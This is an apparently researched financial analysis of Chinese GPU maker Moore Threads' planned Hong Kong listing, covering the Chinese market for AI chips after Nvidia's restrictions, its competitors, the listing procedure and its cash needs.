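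Expensive memory could limit Moore Threads' sales even if the company obtained all it wanted, because companies cannot keep raising prices indefinitely to cover its cost. A private investor told Su Yang that Chinese AI cards cost about 100,000 yuan each in 2026. If they rose to 200,000 or 300,000 yuan in 2027 and only matched Nvidia's H200, the investor expected that large internet companies and AI laboratories could not afford them. Publicly backed computing centres would then have to make up more of the demand.

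### How Nvidia lost its place in China

Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025, according to Dong, who cites the broker Zheshang Securities. The US and Chinese governments have since reduced what Nvidia can sell there.

The United States first restricted Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, but the US government blocked one of these, the H20, in April 2025. In September 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, advised large technology companies to stop using another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Vedomosti's *Китайский разработчик чипов для ИИ Moore Threads планирует листинг в Гонконге* (2026) describes this as effectively a blacklisting.

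In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a faster chip than the H20. From January 2026, the Commerce Department reviewed applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and the chips incurred a 25% tariff when they passed through the US.

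Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million Nvidia H200s for 2026 at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, according to sources cited in Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'* (2026). But deliveries were still negligible in July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 chips delivered under Chinese import licences. US licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By later in the year, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according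 to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

For most of 2026, Beijing was stricter than Washington about Nvidia's H200. A congressional committee found that US officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). China wanted its technology companies to buy domestic chips, even though those companies were short of computing power.

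On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, but it left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company did not explain the decision or say whether the halt was permanent. The US never approved Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for China.

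Two days later Washington restricted another source of Nvidia computing power. Chinese companies had been renting time on chips in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. An exporter now needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China access to computing power above a set limit. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on the German investment site aktiencheck.de, puts the limit at the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s.

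The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would add computing power equal to 1.3 million H100s in 2027. Rented foreign chips would have provided about half of that. If the new rules block some of those rentals, demand may shift to Chinese chips, provided Chinese factories can make enough.

### If Nvidia's sales resumed

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would provide about as much peak computing speed as 1.2 million of Moore Threads' S5000s, since an H200 is about as fast as an H100 and twice as fast as an S5000. At the roughly 66,000 yuan per GPU estimated from its March cluster contract, Moore Threads' revenue over the twelve months to September would equal sales of only about 60,000 GPUs. At that rate, it would need around 20 years to supply the same computing power.

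The price comparison is less one-sided. At 27,000 dollars, an H200 costs about 180,000 yuan. If an S5000 cost 100,000 yuan, the price Su Yang's investor quoted for Chinese cards in general, the H200 would be about 10% cheaper for the same peak speed, with three times the memory bandwidth and Nvidia's familiar software. At a rough estimate of 66,000 yuan, the S5000 would be more than a quarter cheaper than the H200 for the same speed, even though that figure includes servers and networking.

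Internet companies and AI start-ups would be the most likely customers to leave, because they train large models and already have software written for CUDA. State bodies, telecoms operators and public computing centres would have stronger political reasons to stay with a Chinese supplier. Moore Threads sells to all of these groups but does not disclose how much each buys, so it is impossible to calculate the revenue at risk.

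Moore Threads' revenue rose 55% in the third quarter from the quarter before, even though Nvidia made 2.4 billion dollars of licensed sales in roughly the same months, about ten times Moore Threads' revenue. Limited competition from the H200 evidently did not stop Moore Threads from growing. This evidence is only partial, because some of the chips Nvidia sold may never have reached the mainland, and Moore Threads' customers may have ordered before Nvidia's chips arrived.

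Moore Threads' shares also held up when Washington first cleared Nvidia's H200 in December 2025. They rose 19% to 750 yuan on 10 December, as Qin (2025) reported in *Moore Threads Shares Gain on New GPU Architecture Plan*. But the company had just announced a new chip architecture, and the shares were in a frantic first week of trading, so the rise is poor evidence that investors were unworried about competition from Nvidia.

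Large-scale H200 imports would probably help Moore Threads in one way. Each H200 comes with its own HBM, so Chinese chip companies would compete less for memory and wafers, which might become cheaper. But Moore Threads would already own billions of yuan of parts bought during the shortage, and might have to write down their value just as customers gained a better alternative.

Beijing is unlikely to allow unlimited chip imports after a year of restricting them. It seems more likely to permit a small supply for companies that train the largest models and press everyone else to buy Chinese chips. Moore Threads could cope with that, though it might have to lower its prices.

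### If the market stayed closed

Dong considers what would happen if Nvidia's share of the market fell from 55% in 2025 to 8% in 2026. Chinese suppliers would have another 47 percentage points to divide between them. The halt in November makes a large fall more likely.

The market is also growing. The research firm IDC expects Chinese spending on servers with AI chips to rise from 37.7 billion dollars in 2025 to 150.1 billion in 2030. In the 2025 market, 47 percentage points would be worth nearly 18 billion dollars, about 30 times Moore Threads' revenue over the twelve months to September. Server spending covers many parts besides GPUs, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but the gap is wide enough that Moore Threads would hardly need to worry about finding buyers. Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese government also intends to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data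 centres over five years, which would add to demand.

In that situation, Moore Threads' sales would depend mainly on how many wafers and how much memory it could obtain. In June, Cambricon had more than twice as much money in inventory and prepayments as Moore Threads, and Huawei has its own HBM. Caixin Global links the Hong Kong plan partly to this competition for supplies. More money would help Moore Threads reserve capacity, but it would not add capacity at SMIC before the machines arrive.

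A market closed to Nvidia would also give Moore Threads more time to persuade developers to learn MUSA. Customers that had spent months adapting their software to the S5000 would be less likely to leave if Nvidia returned. This could be the most lasting benefit, because it would continue even if Washington or Beijing changed its policy.

### The Chinese competition

Cambricon is well ahead of Moore Threads in sales and profit. The table gives results for January to September 2026 in millions of yuan. Cambricon's figures are from IT之家, and MetaX's are the company's own forecast from 15 October.

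| | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit | Adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 9,526 | 107% | 3,715 | 3,523 |
| Moore Threads | 3,290 | about 320% | 38 | −131 |
| MetaX (forecast) | 2,541–3,106 | 106–151% | 587–717 | 223–302 |

Cambricon had revenue of 3.53 billion yuan and a net profit of 1.40 billion in the third quarter. Its staff share scheme sets a 2026 revenue target of at least 13.5 billion yuan, and reaching it would require nearly 4 billion in the fourth quarter.

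Cambricon owes part of its lead to timing. Its Siyuan 590 was ready when American controls pushed internet companies towards Chinese chips, and one customer provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024. Moore Threads' S4000, which came out in December 2023, reached only 100 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, compared with 256 to 345 for the Siyuan 590. By the time Moore Threads had the S5000 in volume, Cambricon already had a very large customer and the money to reserve more supplies.

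Moore Threads has overtaken MetaX in sales, since its nine-month revenue was higher than the top of MetaX's forecast. The exceptionally weak third quarter of 2025 makes Moore Threads' growth rate look better than it is. MetaX earns more profit on less revenue, but much of its net profit comes from investments. In the first half, it made a net profit of 612 million yuan after gains of 887 million on the value of its investments, which it acknowledged might not recur. MetaX is also ahead on adjusted profit, which is a fairer comparison.

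Iluvatar made a first-half profit of 106 million yuan only because of its stake in SJ Semiconductor, while Biren and Enflame lost money. Of the listed Chinese AI chip designers that Dong compares, only Cambricon earned a substantial profit from its main business in that period.

Huawei is probably the strongest Chinese competitor. In December 2025, analysts placed Moore Threads in a second tier behind Huawei and Cambricon, according to Qin. Huawei designs its own AI chips, has access to SMIC's best processes and sells complete systems. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that Huawei expects its next AI chip to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. That could further strain SMIC's capacity just as Moore Threads needs wafers for Huashan.

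Nvidia's market share is estimated at 55%, but reliable figures for the Chinese suppliers are harder to find. Moore Threads' 2025 revenue was about 0.6% of IDC's figure for the Chinese AI server market that year. Its share of chip sales was higher, because IDC's figure includes the rest of each server, but still very small.

Alibaba and Baidu are potential customers that also compete with Moore Threads. Alibaba designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, and Baidu through Kunlunxin. Each can use these chips in its own data centres, so it needs to buy fewer from outside. The November rules could slow them down, since Reuters expects the restrictions at TSMC to affect technology giants with in-house chips as well as independent designers. If they cannot get enough of their own chips made, they may buy more from companies like Moore Threads, but they may also try to outbid it for manufacturing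 capacity at SMIC.

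## How does a Shanghai-listed company list in Hong Kong, and how far has Moore Threads got?

Before it can sell H-shares, Moore Threads needs the agreement of its shareholders, the Hong Kong exchange and the CSRC. The process commonly takes six months to a year for a company that already has A-shares. Moore Threads' board approved the plan on 7 August 2026. A month later the International Financing Review (IFR), a trade publication on capital markets, reported that the company had applied to the exchange confidentially. There was no report of a hearing or a listing by 6 December.

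The periods in the table are typical ones, and some of the steps overlap.

| Step | Who can stop it | Usual time | Moore Threads on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The directors | One meeting | Approved on 7 August |
| Shareholder vote | Holders of more than a third of the votes cast | At least 15 days' notice | Result unclear, but probably held by September |
| Appointment of sponsors | The banks | At least two months before applying | Banks not named in reports of the filing |
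| Application (form A1) | The exchange, which can return it | Valid for six months | Reported on 8 September from unnamed sources |
| Filing with the CSRC | The CSRC and other ministries | 20 working days on paper, often months | Unconfirmed |
| Listing committee hearing | The committee or Hong Kong's securities regulator | Several months after applying | No report of one |
| Prospectus and pricing | The company, its banks or a lack of buyers | About a week | Not reached |
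| First trading day | The exchange, if conditions are not met | About two working days after pricing | Not reached |

### The shareholder vote

Selling new shares changes a company's capital and its articles, and Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast to approve either change. Zhang's 30.9% stake is more than a third of the votes cast if turnout is below about 93%, so the listing can't realistically go ahead without Zhang's support. If turnout fell below 46%, Zhang's votes alone could pass it.

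Small investors have little chance of stopping the plan. Moore Threads' draft articles require the company to count small investors' votes separately on major matters that affect their interests, and to publish the result. A shareholder can also ask a court within 60 days to cancel a resolution if the company broke the rules in calling the meeting or holding the vote, unless the fault was minor and made no real difference.

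MetaX was eight weeks ahead of Moore Threads at this stage. Its board met on 12 June 2026 to prepare a Hong Kong listing and called a shareholder meeting for 29 June. The form for voting by proxy lists 13 resolutions. The resolution on the offering plan is split into 12 separate votes, including votes on the size of the sale, the pricing method, the timing and the choice of banks. Other resolutions cover the use of the money, how long the authorisation lasts, and insurance against claims over the prospectus. The form gives no figure for the size of the offering, so it can't be used to judge whether MetaX wants to raise more or less than Moore Threads.

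MetaX also had to change its board. The independent director Liu Xinrui resigned, and the company linked the change to Hong Kong's listing rules. This may be because those rules generally require a mainland company to have an independent director who lives in Hong Kong. MetaX said Liu would stay until shareholders elected a successor, because independent directors would otherwise make up less than a third of the board. Moore Threads is making smaller changes of the same kind. Its draft articles limit the audit committee to non-executive directors, who do not also manage the company.

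MetaX's shareholders approved the plan, according to Internet Info Agency's *Moore Threads Plans H-Share IPO in Hong Kong* (2026). The source is a brief item from a small outlet, but the result is unsurprising.

The date of Moore Threads' own vote is less clear. The company has to give 15 days' notice of an extraordinary meeting, so if it called one as soon as it published the plan, shareholders could have voted from about 25 August, two weeks before IFR's report. Companies normally get shareholder approval before they apply, so if IFR is right, the vote had probably taken place by the time of its report. Moore Threads has to publish the result in Shanghai, even if its Hong Kong application is confidential.

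### Sponsors and the application

A sponsor is an investment bank that checks a company's claims, helps write the prospectus and submits the application. It is legally responsible for this work and can refuse to go ahead if it is not satisfied. In January 2026 the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's securities regulator, ordered sponsors to review their work because of serious deficiencies in new listing documents. Sponsors therefore have good reason to be careful with a company whose suppliers and largest customers are hard to identify from public sources.

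A company normally can't apply until two months after it formally appoints its sponsor. If Moore Threads applied by 8 September, it must have appointed one by about 8 July, a month before the board's approval. This is consistent with The Standard's August report of talks with advisers, because the company may already have hired some of them.

A company formally applies for a Main Board listing by submitting form A1, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *消息：月之暗面秘密申请港股IPO 拟募资30亿美元*, an article on another confidential applicant, the AI start-up Moonshot AI. The company submits the form with a nearly complete draft of the prospectus, called the application proof. If the draft is not substantially complete, the exchange returns the application, and the company must wait at least eight weeks before reapplying.

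A returned application becomes public even if the company filed it confidentially. The exchange, which belongs to Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEX), used to name only the applicant and the sponsor. Since July 2026 it has also named the lawyers, accountants and other advisers, and given its reasons for returning the application. Some law and accounting firms objected that this would embarrass advisers who had done nothing wrong. HKEX replied that the list shows who took part and does not assign blame.

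### Which financial test Moore Threads can pass

To list on the Main Board by the ordinary route, a company needs to pass one of three financial tests and have a trading record of three financial years, which Moore Threads has.

| Test | Main requirements | Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | HK$35 million in the latest year and HK$45 million in total over the two years before | Fails because of its losses |
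| Market value, revenue and cash flow | Market value of HK$2 billion, revenue of HK$500 million and HK$100 million of operating cash inflow over three years | Fails on cash flow |
| Market value and revenue | Market value of HK$4 billion and revenue of HK$500 million in the latest year | Passes |

Moore Threads' 2025 revenue was 1.51 billion yuan (about HK$1.75 billion), more than three times the amount required. At 305 yuan a share, its market value was about HK$166 billion, roughly 40 times the minimum. The recent fall in the share price therefore doesn't threaten its eligibility.

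The return to profit in the third quarter does not affect eligibility either. Even if Moore Threads reports a profit for 2026, the profit test would still include its 2025 loss of 1.0 billion yuan. The test also excludes income from outside a company's ordinary business, so one-off gains would help little.

Moore Threads could also consider Chapter 18C of the listing rules, a separate route for "specialist technology companies", including chip designers. It admits companies with much less revenue but adds conditions on research spending and earlier investment by experienced outside investors. Until July 2026, a company that could pass one of the three ordinary tests had to use the ordinary route. HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026) announced that such companies could now choose either route. Moore Threads has little reason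 to accept the extra conditions, since it easily passes the ordinary market value and revenue test.

### What the confidential filing hides

Since 24 July 2026, two weeks before Moore Threads' board approved the listing, the Hong Kong exchange has let every new applicant file its draft prospectus confidentially (a "non-public filing"). Before that, most applicants published the draft when they applied. Only biotech companies, specialist technology companies and certain companies already listed abroad could file confidentially without a waiver from the exchange. Moore Threads would have needed a waiver, because it passed an ordinary financial test and so could not use the specialist technology route.

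Investors would learn a good deal about Moore Threads from a draft prospectus. Hong Kong prospectuses normally give the percentage of sales that comes from the five largest customers and the percentage of purchases that comes from the five largest suppliers, though companies often call them "Customer A" or "Supplier B" instead of naming them. They also include audited accounts, a long list of risks and a plan for spending the money raised. Until Moore Threads publishes a draft, investors can't check IFR's account of the offering against the company's own. The company can also leave out the usual early announcement of its overall coordinators, the banks that manage the sale of the shares, which helps to explain why press reports of the filing don't name any banks.

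HKEX's reasons for allowing this include protecting sensitive data and letting companies control when they speak to investors. It also argues that early drafts are an unreliable guide because they often change during the review. A Chinese GPU maker has another reason to keep its draft private, because a public one could help American officials work out who makes its chips or memory and restrict those suppliers too.

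The disadvantage is that investors get less time to study the company. Some respondents to HKEX's consultation asked about a minimum period between the first public draft and the start of the share sale, but HKEX decided not to set one. A company can publish an updated draft earlier if the draft includes the regulators' comments so far and warns readers that nobody has approved it.

IFR's report did not force Moore Threads to publish anything in Hong Kong. Under the previous guidance, HKEX could require a company to publish its draft if news of a confidential application leaked. HKEX removed that provision in July, partly because companies listed elsewhere may have to disclose their plans under their home market's rules. It specifically mentioned companies with A-shares.

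Moore Threads still has to follow Shanghai's disclosure rules. Chinese securities law requires a listed company to announce promptly any event likely to have a large effect on its share price. A company can sometimes delay an announcement while it keeps the matter secret, but the delay becomes harder to justify once the news leaks or trading becomes unusual. Moore Threads must also publish its board's decisions on the listing, the result of the shareholder vote and its regular financial reports. It does not have to publish the draft prospectus in Shanghai while it remains confidential in Hong Kong.

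Mainland companies usually announce in Shanghai that they have applied in Hong Kong, but it is less clear how soon they must do so after a confidential filing. The evidence for Moore Threads' application is an IFR report citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Standard and etnet (2026), the website of 經濟通, both repeated it without confirmation from the company. The report is plausible because IFR specialises in share sales and gave both a minimum size of 1 billion US dollars and the planned uses of the money. But the amount is an early estimate, and the share price has fallen by about a quarter since then.

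Hong Kong's publicity rules also discourage the company from saying much. A new applicant can't release promotional material about its share sale in Hong Kong until the exchange has reviewed the material. If the applicant breaks this rule, the exchange can suspend its review of the listing application and delay the listing until the effect of the publicity has worn off. Moore Threads can still present new chips at its developer conference on 29 December, but promoting the H-shares there would be unwise.

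### The filing with the CSRC

Since March 2023, mainland companies have had to file with the CSRC within three working days of applying for a first listing outside the mainland. The CSRC has 20 working days to deal with a complete filing. That period excludes time spent waiting for the company's answers or consulting other ministries, so a filing can take several months.

The CSRC calls this a filing, not an approval, but it can block a listing. Its grounds for doing so include a threat to national security, certain recent crimes by the company or its controlling shareholders, an investigation into serious offences, and a major dispute over who owns the controlling stake. National security matters most for Moore Threads, because the Chinese government treats advanced chips as strategic. Officials might want to limit what the prospectus reveals about the supply chain. But they also want Chinese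 chip companies to have enough capital to replace Nvidia, so they are more likely to ask for changes than to refuse the listing.

When the CSRC is satisfied, it issues a notice that the company has completed its filing. If the company doesn't list within 12 months of the notice, it must update the filing. Applicants generally need the notice before their hearing in Hong Kong. One draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the exchange's website for company documents, cites a notice dated 10 July 2026 but still has the details of the share sale blacked out.

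Whether Moore Threads has filed is unconfirmed. A company that applies confidentially to list abroad can ask the CSRC to postpone publishing details of its filing, so a missing entry in the regulator's public records would not prove that the company had not filed.

### The review and the hearing

Staff at the exchange and the SFC read the application and send questions, which the company and its sponsor must answer. The application then goes to the exchange's listing committee, whose members come mainly from the finance industry, listed companies and investors. The committee can approve the listing, refuse it or require changes first. The SFC has a separate legal power to object.

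In October 2024 the exchange and the SFC promised to finish their part of the review of a good application within 40 working days. They also introduced a fast track for large A-share companies, with one round of questions and a limit of 30 working days. To qualify, a company needs an expected market value of at least HK$10 billion and a legal opinion that it has followed the A-share rules in all important respects for two full financial years.

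Moore Threads is easily large enough for the fast track. But it had been listed in Shanghai for only nine months when it reportedly applied, so on a strict reading it could not show two full years of compliance. If it had qualified and filed by 8 September, the regulators' 30 working days would have ended in late October. No hearing had been reported by 6 December, which is consistent with the normal timetable, but also with a fast-track application delayed by the CSRC or by the company's slow answers.

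The exchange also has a long queue. On 26 June 2026 it had 443 active public applications, including 116 from companies with A-shares, according to KPMG's *Chinese Mainland and Hong Kong IPO Markets* (2026). Confidential filings took the total to more than 500, a record. Only 24 companies with A-shares completed a Hong Kong listing in the first half of the year, up from seven a year earlier. At that rate, listing all 116 would take nearly two and a half years. Some will withdraw, and the exchange doesn't handle applications strictly in order, but an applicant should probably expect delays.

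Moore Threads' place on the US Entity List does not prevent a Hong Kong listing. Biren, which is also on the list, raised HK$6.4 billion in one of the ten largest Hong Kong listings of the first half of 2026, according to KPMG. But the exchange considers the risks that sanctions create for investors, so it has probably asked Moore Threads how it would obtain chips and memory if the US tightened its rules again.

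An application normally lapses after six months, although a company can renew it with updated documents. If Moore Threads filed in early September, its application would lapse around early March 2027. The latest audited figures in a prospectus also can't be more than six months old. Figures to the end of June would be too old after 31 December, and the company would then need audited accounts to at least the end of September.

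A listing before the end of 2026 is therefore unlikely. Moore Threads would have to pass its hearing by early December, publish a prospectus almost immediately and sell the shares around Christmas. The first half of 2027 is more realistic if the application is still active and the CSRC agrees.

### From the prospectus to the first trade

After a successful hearing, the company publishes a nearly final prospectus called the post-hearing information pack. If the company applied confidentially and has not chosen to publish earlier, this is the first version the public sees. Mainland companies usually also announce in Shanghai that the committee has considered their application, so Moore Threads' A-shareholders should learn of a hearing at about the same time.

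The banks then ask large investors how many shares they want and at what price. Some become cornerstone investors, who must keep their shares for six months. The company publishes the final prospectus, the public applies for shares over several days, and the company and its banks agree on a price. If demand is too weak, they can reduce, postpone or cancel the offering, even if they have every approval.

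Under rules that HKEX (2025) introduced in August 2025, if a company also has A-shares, its publicly held H-shares must make up at least 10% of all its shares or be worth at least HK$3 billion. H-shares that investors can sell immediately must make up at least 5% of all its shares or be worth at least HK$600 million.

The fixed amounts let a highly valued company make a fairly small offering. To reach 10%, Moore Threads would have to issue about 52 million H-shares, worth roughly HK$18.5 billion at the late November price of its A-shares. Under the fixed amount, it needs to issue only HK$3 billion worth. IFR's figure of at least US$1 billion (HK$7.8 billion) is about 2.6 times that minimum but much less than 10% of the company.

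At least 40% of the shares on offer must initially go to investors who bid during the price-setting process, excluding cornerstone investors. The company can choose between two methods for the public's portion:

- The public's portion starts at 5% and increases with demand, up to 35% if the public applies for at least 100 times the initial amount.
- The company fixes the public's portion in advance at between 10% and 60%, and it does not change with demand.

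In a HK$7.8 billion sale, the first method would give the public between HK$390 million and HK$2.7 billion of shares. The public received 24% of the Shanghai offering after heavy demand, and similar demand in Hong Kong could give it a larger share.

Trading usually begins about two working days after pricing. Hong Kong has no daily price limit like the 20% limit on Moore Threads' A-shares in Shanghai. If important news came out on the first day, the H-shares could rise or fall by more than 20% while the A-shares stopped at the limit, and the two prices might take several sessions to adjust.

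## Why sell more shares now, and at what price?

Moore Threads mainly needs the Hong Kong money because it pays suppliers long before customers pay it. The company had spent only about a quarter of its Shanghai proceeds by June 2026, but it has committed most of the rest to three chip projects. Raising 1 billion US dollars at the late November share price of about 305 yuan would give new investors about 4.4% of the company. That is a modest cost to existing shareholders if the price is fair, but the price makes sense only if revenue grows very fast for several more years.

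### The official reasons

In August, the company said it was planning the listing to expand internationally, recruit, and improve its governance and competitiveness. This is close to standard wording. MetaX gives nearly the same reasons for its own Hong Kong plan in its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026).

In August, Moore Threads said it planned to spend the money on product research and commercialisation, a wider ecosystem around its chips, and investments and acquisitions in the supply chain, according to 經濟通. A list obtained by IFR in September and reported by The Standard adds a sales network and general working capital (money for inventory and everyday bills).

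International expansion is the least convincing of the official reasons, at least for the next year or two. The cluster sites Moore Threads named in August were Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou, all in China, according to 聯合新聞網. While chips are scarce, every GPU the company exports is one it can't sell to a Chinese customer. Its place on the US Entity List will also put off some foreign partners.

China's own rules could also hinder overseas sales. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft might restrict the software that keeps thousands of GPUs working together, which a foreign buyer of a KUAE cluster would need. Single graphics cards should be easier to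 export. The controls shouldn't affect the share sale, because selling H-shares does not transfer technology.

Recruitment is a better reason to list in Hong Kong than to sell a lot of shares there. Engineers outside the mainland can sell H-shares more easily than A-shares, which makes H-shares more useful as pay. But Moore Threads paid its whole staff only 236 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion (about 6.67 billion yuan) would cover the payroll for about seven years.

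Improving governance would require raising even less money, because a second regulator and a Hong Kong prospectus would give shareholders more information, especially about customers and suppliers, whatever the size of the offering.

Research and inventory cost much more. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 769 million yuan on research, and its inventory grew by 2.2 billion yuan. Together, these amounts equal nearly half of what a $1 billion offering would raise.

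Acquisitions are harder to assess because press reports of the plan name no target. A stake in a packaging company or another supplier could help Moore Threads get more chips made. Iluvatar may hope for the same from its stake in SJ Semiconductor. But a budget for unnamed acquisitions gives managers a lot of freedom, and shareholders should want the prospectus to limit that freedom.

### What remains of the Shanghai money

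By the end of June 2026, Moore Threads had spent 1.98 billion of the 7.58 billion yuan it had kept from the Shanghai offering, according to 中金在线's *摩尔线程赴港上市：钱不够用时再去融资，已经太晚了* (2026). It spent 1.81 billion of that in the first half of the year. Of the rest, about 2.9 billion was in certificates of deposit and similar low-risk products, and 2.73 billion was in dedicated bank accounts.

A Chinese company has to spend the proceeds of a share sale on the projects it described to investors. Moore Threads' April 2026 report on the proceeds gives the following plan, in millions of yuan:

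| Project | Budget from the proceeds | Spent by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chip for training and inference | 2,357 | 77 |
| New graphics chip | 2,351 | 91 |
| New AI system-on-chip | 1,862 | 0 |
| Working capital | 1,006 | 2 |
| Total | 7,576 | 170 |

A system-on-chip combines a GPU with other processors, for use in devices such as laptops and robots. The company expects all three chip projects to run until December 2028.

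Research spending in the first half was much less than the 1.81 billion yuan the company drew from the proceeds, so part of that money probably went to working capital or equipment. About 5.6 billion yuan was unspent at the end of June. The working capital budget is only about 1 billion, so at least 4.6 billion of that was reserved for the chip projects, and Moore Threads couldn't simply spend it on memory chips for the S5000.

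A week after the Shanghai listing, the board allowed the company to put up to 7.5 billion yuan of idle proceeds into low-risk products. Some investors asked why it had raised money only to invest it. 中金在线 replies that 7.5 billion was a ceiling and that companies usually spend such proceeds over about three years. This is a fair defence of investing the idle proceeds, but a weaker one of raising more money eight months later. The company's cash flow provides the best case for that.

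### How long the cash will last

Moore Threads had 7.69 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of March 2026. Its operations used about 1.82 billion yuan over the next six months, leaving roughly 5.9 billion at the end of September, not counting equipment purchases or new loans. At the rate of the previous twelve months, when operations used 4.77 billion yuan, the remaining money would last about 15 months, until the end of 2027.

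Equipment purchases could use up the company's money much sooner. It paid 746 million yuan for equipment and other long-term assets in the first quarter, about 20 times as much as a year earlier, according to its first-quarter report. If it kept buying at that pace and borrowed nothing more, the money would run out in about April 2027. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a young company's equipment purchases are uneven and it has been able to borrow.

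The amount it can spend freely is much smaller. The same method gives about 7 billion yuan at the end of June, including 5.6 billion in unspent proceeds from its Shanghai listing. The remaining 1.4 billion was about as much as inventory had grown in the second quarter. Chinese rules let a company temporarily use idle proceeds as working capital with its board's approval, but it has to put the money back. Moore Threads had not done this by the end of 2025.

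Moore Threads could borrow more from banks instead. Its liabilities were only 32% of total assets at the end of September, according to IT之家's *摩尔线程 2026 年前三季度归母净利润 3769.73 万元，营收 32.89 亿元同比增长 319.15%* (2026). Based on its first-quarter accounts, the company appears to pay about 2.5% a year on its loans. Borrowing 6.67 billion yuan at that rate would cost about 42 million yuan a quarter, more than twice the third quarter's adjusted profit. Selling shares is also safer for a business with such uneven sales, because loans would have to be repaid, perhaps just when demand had weakened and its stock had lost value.

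An offering of 1 billion dollars would cover another 17 months of cash outflow at the recent rate, before offering costs. It would also help Moore Threads keep up with competitors that can reserve supplies early. Enflame had 7.43 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, 經濟通 reports, and MetaX had more than 8.5 billion in cash and financial investments when it began planning its own Hong Kong listing.

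### Buying back shares while issuing new ones

Moore Threads announced a share buyback in November of up to 1 billion yuan, about 15% of what a 1-billion-dollar offering would raise. Caixin reports that the company will fund the buyback with its own or borrowed money, not the money it raised in Shanghai.

Buying back A-shares while selling new H-shares has some logic. The repurchased shares are for staff, so the company can reward employees without creating new shares. The buyback uses yuan, while a Hong Kong offering brings in foreign currency. Supporting the A-share price also helps the offering, since investors will use that price to judge what an H-share is worth. If the offer price were 10% higher as a result, Moore Threads could raise the same amount with about 9% fewer new shares.

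The buyback is harder to defend as a use of scarce cash. If the directors think the shares are cheap at 305 yuan, they should be reluctant to sell nearly seven times as many as the company would buy back, at that price or less. If they think the price is fair, the money would probably be better spent on memory and wafers. The company announced the buyback two weeks before 39.55% of its shares became tradable, probably partly to support the share price.

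### What Hong Kong offers

Moore Threads raised yuan in Shanghai, and China restricts how companies move yuan abroad. A Hong Kong offering would bring in Hong Kong dollars, which the company could convert freely and spend on foreign staff, parts or acquisitions. It could also buy a foreign company partly with H-shares, because the sellers could trade them without access to the mainland market.

A Hong Kong listing would make it easier for overseas investors to buy the shares, though some already own them. At the end of March, the two largest holders of freely tradable A-shares were UBS and Merrill Lynch International, which together held about 742,000 shares. Bu found Morgan Stanley, UBS, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan among the ten largest such holders in September. Banks like these often hold shares for clients, so the list of holders does not show who ultimately owns the shares.

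The Hong Kong market was very strong when Moore Threads announced its plan. Companies had raised more than 42 billion US dollars in initial offerings there in 2026, the most in six years, according to *Com "boom" da IA, fabricante chinesa de chips se prepara para abrir* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centres, had raised 6.8 billion of that in July. In the first half of the year, new listings raised about three times as much in Hong Kong as in Shanghai, according to KPMG.

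An offering of US$1 billion (HK$7.8 billion) would be large but not exceptional. It would have ranked sixth in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026. The median offering by a mainland company in that period was HK$1.22 billion, according to the law firm Han Kun's *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结* (2026). The 24 companies that already had A-shares raised an average of about HK$5.1 billion.

中金在线 argues that this market is the real reason for the hurry. It says a company that waits until it is short of cash gets worse terms, so Moore Threads should raise money while its sales are growing and investors still want shares in Chinese GPU makers. Demand for Biren's shares supports this, since the public applied for more than 2,300 times the number on offer in January 2026.

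The argument for selling more shares was stronger in August than in December. Moore Threads' share price has roughly halved since then, so raising the same amount now would require about twice as many new shares. The company could wait for the price to recover, because the shareholders' authorisation lasts 24 months from their vote, until about the second half of 2028. But its cash may not last that long without other funding.

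### Who may buy the shares

Since January 2025, the US Treasury has barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that design advanced AI chips. The rules exempt shares that trade on a stock exchange, provided the buyer gets no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. Americans can therefore generally buy Moore Threads' A-shares, and they could probably buy its H-shares once trading began.

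It is less clear whether the exception would let them buy new shares directly in the offering. Moore Threads could avoid the problem by excluding investors in the US, as the battery maker CATL did in its 2025 Hong Kong listing. CATL still raised HK$41 billion, so a very large offering is possible without them.

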